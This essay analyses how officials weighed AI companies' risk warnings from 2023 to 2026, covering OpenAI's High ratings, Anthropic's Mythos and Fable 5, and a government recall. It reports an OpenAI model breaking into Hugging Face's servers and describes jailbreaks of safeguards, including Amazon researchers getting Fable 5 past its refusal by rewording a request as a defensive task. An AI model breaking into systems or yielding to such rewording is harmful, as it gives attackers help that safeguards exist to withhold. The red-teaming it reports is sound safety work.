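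Altman also said that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools "vastly outweigh the risks", and that the company had spent more than six months testing GPT-4, then its latest model. He kept this reassurance separate from the warning. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme for such a vast technology, he replied that the scheme was meant for much more powerful future systems. Senator Jon Ossoff asked which abilities should trigger the licensing requirement, and Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents.

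The warning was still easy to misunderstand. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman responded about jobs, and Gary Marcus, who was also testifying, pointed out that he had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

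Two weeks later he signed a much blunter statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. As quoted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, it began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Several senators treated Altman's request as going against his own interests. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". Lindsey Graham told Altman he was on the right track. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the proposed agency and whether he made a lot of money, and Altman replied that he owned no shares in OpenAI. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency.

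Graham was much harder on Christina Montgomery of IBM, who told the senators that AI systems "are within our control today" and that no new agency was needed. He said he could not understand her position on a technology that might be the most transformative ever. IBM sounded calmer than OpenAI and got a worse reception, although Graham was mainly objecting to Montgomery's answer about the agency.

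OpenAI risked little when Altman asked for licensing, because Congress had no licensing bill close to passing. His request was therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Durbin supposed. A licensing requirement might also have protected OpenAI from new competitors, although Altman asked the senators to exempt start-ups, researchers and open-source projects working below the threshold.

### SB 1047 and the second hearing

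SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety plans and tests for catastrophic risks from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required no licence, so in that respect it was less strict than what Altman had proposed. In August Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that the federal government should handle risks to national security, and that the bill would slow innovation and push talented people out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

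Kwon's preference for federal rules was at least consistent with Altman's earlier testimony, which had asked for a federal agency. It became harder to argue that OpenAI's position was consistent after Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. Asked about the milder idea of having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

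The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, had opened the hearing by attacking AI safety rules and complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported them. Altman said Cruz's remarks had inspired him, and put aside his prepared text to talk about his childhood in St. Louis and American innovation. Cruz later cited the witnesses in support of his own view, saying in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that all four had agreed a "heavy-handed regulatory approach" would be disastrous.

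Not everyone on the committee wanted the same thing. Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, said Congress still needed to pass her bill on NIST standards. Lisa Blunt Rochester asked Altman about honouring OpenAI's charter, its founding statement of principles, as Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing* (2025) records. But the senators were largely friendly and deferential, according to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*

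Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) compared Altman's 2023 and 2025 testimonies. By the second, he no longer supported approval before release, although the evidence of danger had grown. In February 2025 OpenAI had written that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. That is close to one of the triggers he had suggested to Ossoff, although he had been describing new agents, not known ones. Someone defending Altman could say that in 2023 he had wanted a licence for only the most powerful models, and that in 2025 he was rejecting a burdensome European system, but this would not explain why his support ended as the evidence grew.

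The government had changed too, and Zvi Mowshowitz guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a very different mood in Washington. If so, officials could learn little about AI risk from either testimony, since each suited the senators who heard it. The reversal seems not to have hurt Altman with Cruz, who had disliked the original position. That fits the experiments in which part of the penalty for backing down came from people's views of the policy itself.

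### Rating a model High without proof

While its public position on regulation shifted, OpenAI also issued more technical warnings. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, the company rates models on their ability to cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is rated High in biology if it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is rated High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, such as by carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A higher level, Critical, covers entirely new routes to severe harm.

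OpenAI can release a model rated High once it judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI also writes the standard and runs most of the tests.

OpenAI can seldom prove that a model has reached the High threshold. A direct test would mean giving novices a model and seeing whether they could make something lethal. Developers instead use substitutes, such as questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures. If a model does well enough that OpenAI cannot rule out High capability, the company may treat it as High. This is sensible because an unnecessary High rating mostly results in some blocked requests and extra monitoring, while a missed one could lead to deaths.

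OpenAI first did this for a product launch in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites and run programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was rating the model High in biology as a precaution. The company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. One automated monitor flagged conversations about biology, and a second, slower one determined whether to block the answer. OpenAI could also suspend users who kept making dangerous requests. By releasing the product, OpenAI was claiming that these measures had reduced the risk enough to meet its own standard.

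That September, OpenAI wrote that Britain's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that it had fixed some of them. The disclosure supports OpenAI's claim that it takes outside testing seriously, but it also suggests that the safeguards were less complete than a reader of the rating might have assumed.

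GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. It solved about 78% of OpenAI's capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, up from about 67% for its predecessor. The company again said it lacked definitive proof that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. It trained the model to refuse malicious requests, monitored use, sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model, and let security professionals apply for fuller access. As with ChatGPT agent, OpenAI concluded that the model was safe enough to release with these measures.

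The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards to stop a High-rated model from acting against its developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. If so, the company had broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, admitted that its wording was ambiguous, and said it had complied with the law. A precautionary rating can thus become a legal commitment, which makes it more burdensome than a speech to senators and gives a company some reason to avoid it.

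### "High, but safe to release"

An official who reads that a model is rated High but safe to release has to judge both whether the model really has the dangerous ability and whether the safeguards will hold. OpenAI's system cards give many test scores but no probability for either.

Suppose OpenAI rates a model High whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold for that rating, and that the safeguards have a 10% chance of failing badly. The chance that the model is dangerous and its safeguards fail is then 2% if OpenAI is 20% sure the model has crossed the threshold, and 9% if it is 90% sure. Using the earlier 5% threshold for withdrawal, an official would leave the first model on the market and withdraw the second, though both are rated High. If the official puts the chance that the safeguards fail at 50%, the figures rise to 10% and 45%, and the official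 would withdraw both models.

The phrase "no definitive evidence" can also make the official suspicious. The company can use it to take credit for caution if something goes wrong, and to deny that it ever called the model dangerous if a regulator steps in. But an honest company that was unsure would write much the same thing, so the official cannot tell from the wording whether the company is being honest.

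High ratings also become less informative as they become routine. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a High rating for biology a few weeks after giving ChatGPT agent the same rating. Once every flagship model is rated High, an official can't tell from the label whether the newest one is more dangerous than the last, and has to rely almost entirely on what the company reports about its safeguards.

OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.5 shows how little outsiders may be able to add to a developer's own assurances. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards, and that outside testers it had recruited had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak for hacking. But *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test that version, and concluded that "all we have to rely on is OpenAI's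 word." That was true of the last fix but not of the model as a whole, because the institute had tested earlier versions.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In a podcast interview in April 2026, Altman dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos as marketing based on fear. He had an obvious interest in criticizing a rival's strongest product. OpenAI had itself been rating models High for hacking since February, although it had not built a launch around the danger.

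In June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays reports that the aim was to let intelligence agencies look for threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model.

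OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June to about 20 government-approved companies. It had been showing officials the model for a month and had thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The approved organisations could use the model with its safeguards against biological, chemical and cybersecurity misuse either in place or relaxed, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

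In public, OpenAI both cooperated and complained. It described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). The Information reported that Altman told staff agreeing was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. But in a post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, the company wrote that this sort of government access should not become the "long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wide release after further testing and talks, and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July.

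### Did OpenAI get gentler treatment for warning less?

The government appears to have treated OpenAI more leniently than Anthropic. OpenAI received a request and waited 13 days between its preview and its wide release. Anthropic, which had warned much more loudly, received export controls that took its models offline for almost three weeks. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* reports the best evidence of unequal treatment, an open letter from cybersecurity experts. They wrote that other leading models had the same weakness that had prompted the controls on Anthropic, but the government did not pull OpenAI's existing models from the market.

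In other ways the government was strict with OpenAI. Officials approved GPT-5.6's customers one by one, even though nobody had reported a serious flaw in the model. Anthropic, by contrast, had been able to launch Fable 5 to everyone before the government stepped in.

Comparing only two companies also can't isolate the effect of the warnings, because their cases differed in many other ways. Amazon had brought officials a specific complaint about Anthropic's model. The government dealt with OpenAI second, after it had spent two weeks learning how to handle such a dispute and after President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to share models before release. OpenAI had shown officials its model early. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon, and Axios describes personality clashes and poor communication during its negotiations. Any of these differences could explain a milder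 response to OpenAI.

Anthropic's warnings may also have affected how officials treated OpenAI. If they persuaded the government that hacking by AI could be disastrous, they gave officials reason to worry about every model with similar abilities, including OpenAI's, even though OpenAI had called the warnings marketing. OpenAI would then have had to deal with that worry even if it avoided having its own words quoted back at it.

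### OpenAI starts to warn, and a safety leader leaves

OpenAI's tone changed after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. By mid-August the company was slowing work on its most advanced models over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI needs to hit pause* (Albergotti, 2026). In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down. Around the start of October, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed the company's own safety tests.

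The cancellation is the most convincing of these signals, because OpenAI admitted a serious flaw even though this meant giving up a flagship product. It does not prove the company would have been as strict a year earlier, before the break-in made another failure so embarrassing.

That same week David Robinson resigned. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Officials would look in these reports for the reasons behind a High rating. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", and that this no longer worked for such capable systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him as saying that the company was "failing to achieve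 the level of care that I believe is needed" as it sprinted between launches, though he considered his colleagues smart and hardworking. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He also told NPR that the culture at OpenAI was "broken", as Simon (2026) reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

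OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. It had also paused training of its most advanced models, which gives the reply more substance than a promise alone.

Robinson criticised the pace and care of the work. In the published accounts of his essay, he does not call any of the 12 reports false, so an official would be wrong to throw them out. But a safety report depends on many judgements that a reader cannot see, such as when to stop testing and which worrying result to follow up. Robinson, who knew the process better than almost any outsider could, was saying that people at OpenAI made such judgements too hastily.

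Before he left, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) had already listed the head of safety systems, the head of ethics and a former leader of the company's AI safety teams among that year's departures. People leave jobs for many reasons, so the list is weak evidence that anything was wrong. But the departures do make it harder for an official to question an old rating, because some of the people who could best explain it no longer work at OpenAI.

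## Claude Mythos, April to June 2026: a warning and a guarded release

Officials in Washington were already acting on Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos when Altman dismissed that presentation as marketing. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and nine weeks later it released a slightly stronger successor to the public as Claude Fable 5.

### The claims and the tests behind them

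According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to software makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described three examples, all of which the makers had since fixed. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine.

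Anthropic could not describe unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so for many of them it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash. Once a flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April. Few AI safety claims based on secret evidence come with a check like this.

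Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the test results. Mythos Preview solved all 35 capture-the-flag challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set, in every one of ten attempts. In CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, it succeeded on 83% of 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. It also did far better than earlier models at writing *exploits*, working methods of attack, for the Firefox 147 browser. But nearly all of its successful exploits relied on the same two bugs, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. In a harder test by outside evaluators, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, a sealed environment for running untrusted programs.

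Anthropic had warned that the spread of such abilities could have severe consequences, yet it concluded in the system card that "catastrophic risks remain low". That conclusion covered the dangers in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which were chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes, and AI speeding up AI research. It did not cover hacking, and Anthropic noted that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. An official who missed that hacking was excluded might reasonably wonder why a company would hold back a low-risk model.

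Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for security work. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The company also said in April that it eventually wanted everyone to have models this capable, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a weaker model first. It also planned to block clearly malicious requests, such as building a computer worm, and most requests to write exploits in strong public models. It made no such commitment about requests to look for flaws, a routine part of defenders' work.

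### What outsiders found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any challenge at that level. AISI also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

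In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos. It finished that simulation in six of ten attempts, and it finished a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, Shah (2026) took this to mean that Mythos had gained new abilities within a month. But the research group Epoch AI explains that partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April, and that some early tests had used a weaker one. The first independent results had therefore understated the abilities Anthropic was warning about. They also gave sceptics a reason to think that Mythos was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose results were close to those of the weaker version.

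Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 sets of tests into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, and the evidence for a large jump in that skill is strong.

The evidence that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.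 Their lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than earlier AI tools.

Other users were more impressed, according to Epoch AI's summary of their reports. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite human researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. On 2 June Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and it added about 150 organisations to the project. The 10,000 figure counts flaws whether or not they have been fixed, and finding a flaw makes people safer only if it is then fixed.

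Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's abilities were not just hype. The warning was right about the danger of exploits, but it probably overstated how much better Mythos was than earlier models at finding flaws.

### Officials act on the warning

Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials before it announced it to the public. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to make sure the banks were protecting themselves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News.

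Ten days later Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei. In February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and had written that the government "will not do business with them again!" A judge blocked that order in March. *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that by the time of the meeting the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos. This is better evidence that officials believed Anthropic about Mythos than the White House's description of the meeting as "productive and constructive", because they would hardly have sought a model they thought was ordinary from a company Trump had tried to shut out of government.

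David Sacks believed the warning too. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he had accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted to frighten governments into rules that would suit it and hurt smaller companies. On his podcast, he told listeners to ask whether any scare from Anthropic was part of its "Chicken Little routine", but judged that the Mythos warning was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). He reasoned that models which write better code will also find more bugs and learn to combine them, an argument that doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

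Sacks believed the warning but still did not want more oversight. In late May the White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on advanced models, then called off the signing after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump said he did not want a "blocker" on America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June was nearly identical, but it cut the government's early access to new models from up to 90 days to up to 30 days.

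The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Sharing them early would be voluntary, and the order ruled out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

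The order does not mention Mythos or Anthropic, so its link to the April warning is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate inside the administration about advanced models making cyberattacks worse, and the Treasury's leading role fits with Bessent's earlier meeting with the banks. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, but officials can believe a warning and still respond mildly.

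### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power

Others besides Altman and Gary Marcus suspected a sales technique. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, from the technology-business newsletter Stratechery, was sympathetic to people who call Anthropic's statements scaremongering, since the company had released a version of Mythos only two months after saying the model was too dangerous to make public. Anthropic also had investors to impress, as it filed for a stock-market listing in the same six months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*).

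But Stratechery also found Fable 5 so impressive that it accepted the case for a cautious rollout. It thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed their safety arguments, and that those arguments kept leading to policies that were good for business. If so, the warning could easily be both sincere and self-serving, and an official who established that Anthropic meant what it said would still have to check whether it was right.

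Another possible explanation for the limited release is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. Some circumstantial evidence supports this. Once partners had used up their free credits, the model would cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These prices were two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. Even in June, Anthropic expected to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would pay extra until the company had more capacity.

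A chip shortage would explain why Anthropic had few customers for Mythos Preview, but not why it chose organisations that defend important software and barred them from using the model for anything else. A company short only of chips could have sold access to the highest bidders. Still, Anthropic may have been both worried about hacking and short of chips, in which case it gave up fewer sales than its supporters assume.

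Anthropic's supporters reject the theory that its warning was marketing. They say that the company turned away paying customers and that independent tests backed its claims. The tests are the stronger argument, because Anthropic's announcement did not estimate the lost sales and the publicity may have won the company other business.

Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, also said that Mythos was not a "special model", that other companies would have similar systems within a few months, and that Chinese models anyone could download would follow a year to 18 months later. A company would be unlikely to say this to advertise its product. His forecast also meant that the warning could be tested fairly soon, and GPT-5.5 soon partly supported it. AISI found that both models substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast AI's hacking abilities were growing.

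### What Anthropic promised and conceded in June

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 and, for its Glasswing partners, the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Fable 5 a model "that we've made safe for general use". The company supported this with several results:

- In its own tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks.
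- It had paid outside hackers to look for universal jailbreaks, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some of them using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

It also promised to keep records of all use of the two models for 30 days to spot new attacks, and not to train new models on those records.

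Anthropic also conceded that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", and acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards one. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely. It was no longer sure that its old, narrow biology filters were enough, so Fable 5 would pass most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8.

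The 1,000 hours of searching are less reassuring than they may seem. If skilled attackers find one universal jailbreak per 2,000 hours of work on average, a 1,000-hour search would find none about 61% of the time. But 100 such attackers working full time would put in 4,000 hours in the first week, and could expect to find two. A product used by millions of people, some of whom could make money from cyberattacks, might well attract that much effort. The partner's test also used single requests, whereas a real attacker can try again and adapt.

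Anthropic never promised that its filters would block every limited jailbreak. In a footnote, it distinguished universal jailbreaks from "more minor" ones, so a narrow jailbreak would not have contradicted the launch post. But the phrase "safe for general use" was in the first sentence, and an official who had read only that sentence would have expected stronger protection.

The launch also reduced trust in Anthropic for a separate reason. The company had added safeguards that made Fable 5 less useful for developing rival AI models. It disclosed them in the model's system card and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but it had decided not to tell users when they were active. Researchers were furious, and Futurism reports that within about a day Anthropic promised to make the limits visible, telling Wired, "We made the wrong trade-off". Soon after apologising for these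 hidden safeguards, Anthropic asked officials to trust its account of its filters.

### Amodei asks for the power to block releases

Anthropic kept issuing warnings around the launch. On 4 June it published an essay, "When AI builds itself", about how much of Anthropic's research AI was now doing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the essay as a call for the option to slow AI development. On 10 June, the day after the launch and two days before the government forced Fable 5 offline, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview had proved "beyond doubt" that AI models were now of strategic importance to nations.

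Amodei wanted the US government to regulate AI models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests revealed unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter deployment", and he wrote that unsafe releases should be "blocked or reversed". He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

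These conditions matter because someone can consistently support blocking a model after independent tests and object to blocking it without such tests. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) left the conditions out of its headline, and correctly predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using fear as marketing.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made the first accusation, comparing the plan to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generics could never reach the market. It quoted the French technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". The objection has some merit, since a large company can more easily pay for testing, and a developer that lets anyone download its model cannot recall it. But the rules would also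 have applied to Anthropic's own best models, including the one it had launched the day before.

Axios noted that Anthropic's policy ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, so Amodei appeared to risk as little as Altman had when he asked the Senate for licences in 2023. But Anthropic went further than Altman by publishing a legislative proposal and promising substantial money to support it. The government also proved willing to block a model without waiting for a new law, which made the essay much riskier for Anthropic than it had seemed on 10 June.

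### How costly was the warning?

In signalling theory, the $4 million in donations was a sunk cost, though a trivial one for a company of Anthropic's size. The free credits were worth up to $100 million at list prices, but presumably cost Anthropic less to provide. The credits also introduced some of the world's largest companies to a model they would later have to pay for. Keeping Mythos Preview off general sale cost Anthropic only nine weeks of revenue from the model, and the loss was smaller if Anthropic was short of computing power anyway.

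The decision also did little to bind Anthropic. None of its own rules had required it to withhold the model, so it could have changed its mind without breaking any. It had said from the start that it hoped to release similar models with better safeguards, so the June launch did not break a promise, but the April sacrifice was always likely to be temporary. A less sincere company that expected the same publicity might have made all the same sacrifices, so by Spence's test they are weak evidence that Anthropic was candid.

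The flaws themselves are much better evidence, though only of the model's capability. A company with an ordinary model could not have produced a long list of serious, previously unknown bugs in some of the world's most carefully checked software, however much it wanted attention. The list therefore distinguished a capable model from a weak one, as a signal must in Spence's theory. But it didn't show whether the company was candid or opportunistic, because either kind of company could have published it.

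Officials could thus accept the warning without trusting Anthropic, as Sacks did. This helped the company in April, when many of them did not trust it. In June it asked them to believe that its filters worked. As evidence it had a short test by AISI, some results from outside partners, and its own assurances, but nothing equivalent to the patched bugs. The warning had persuaded officials that a failure could be disastrous, but had given them little reason to think that Anthropic would tell them about one.

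## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: officials reject a claim of low risk

Fable 5 had been on general sale for two days when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. Amazon's researchers had got past the model's safeguards and obtained information about software flaws that the model was supposed to withhold. Anthropic could not easily dismiss the complaint as a rival's, because Amazon had invested billions of dollars in the company and supplied much of its computing power. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning.

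Amazon may not have volunteered the warning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. A requested warning is less striking than an unprompted one, but this one still went against Amazon's interest as an investor.

### The recall

Anthropic and the government describe Friday 12 June differently. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and allowed 90 minutes to take the models down. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get the company to withdraw the model. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official, via another outlet, as saying the government acted only "after begging them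 for hours to work with us".

Nolan's source at Anthropic said the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before the 90-minute demand. That is hard to reconcile with hours of earlier talks, although the deadline by itself is not, since officials could have pleaded all morning and set it in the afternoon.

They also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem. David Sacks wrote the next day that the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source familiar with the administration's thinking described the company's first position as "no, we're not going to do anything, this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused.

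Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic's own source said the company's executives told officials that the bypass was simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Those statements don't literally refuse a fix, but an official who had asked for one would probably take them as a refusal.

That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei, on President Trump's instructions, to say that export controls were coming. A letter imposing them arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company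 could not check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Axios reports that Amodei called Lutnick back to say the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model that the public was already using. The controls on Fable 5 lasted until 30 June, and users got the model back on 1 July.

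### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and describes it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked several Claude models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused at first but complied when they reworded the request as an ordinary defensive task. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps.

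Anthropic sought to reassure the public that evening. It said the jailbreak was narrow because it unlocked one kind of help and left the other safeguards working. It also said the flaws the jailbreak had turned up were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass, so an attacker gained nothing from using Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

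The third claim matters most. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if it gets the model to help with even one very harmful task, and a flaw that is minor in one program may be serious in another. But if anyone could already get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing Fable 5 would not keep it from attackers.

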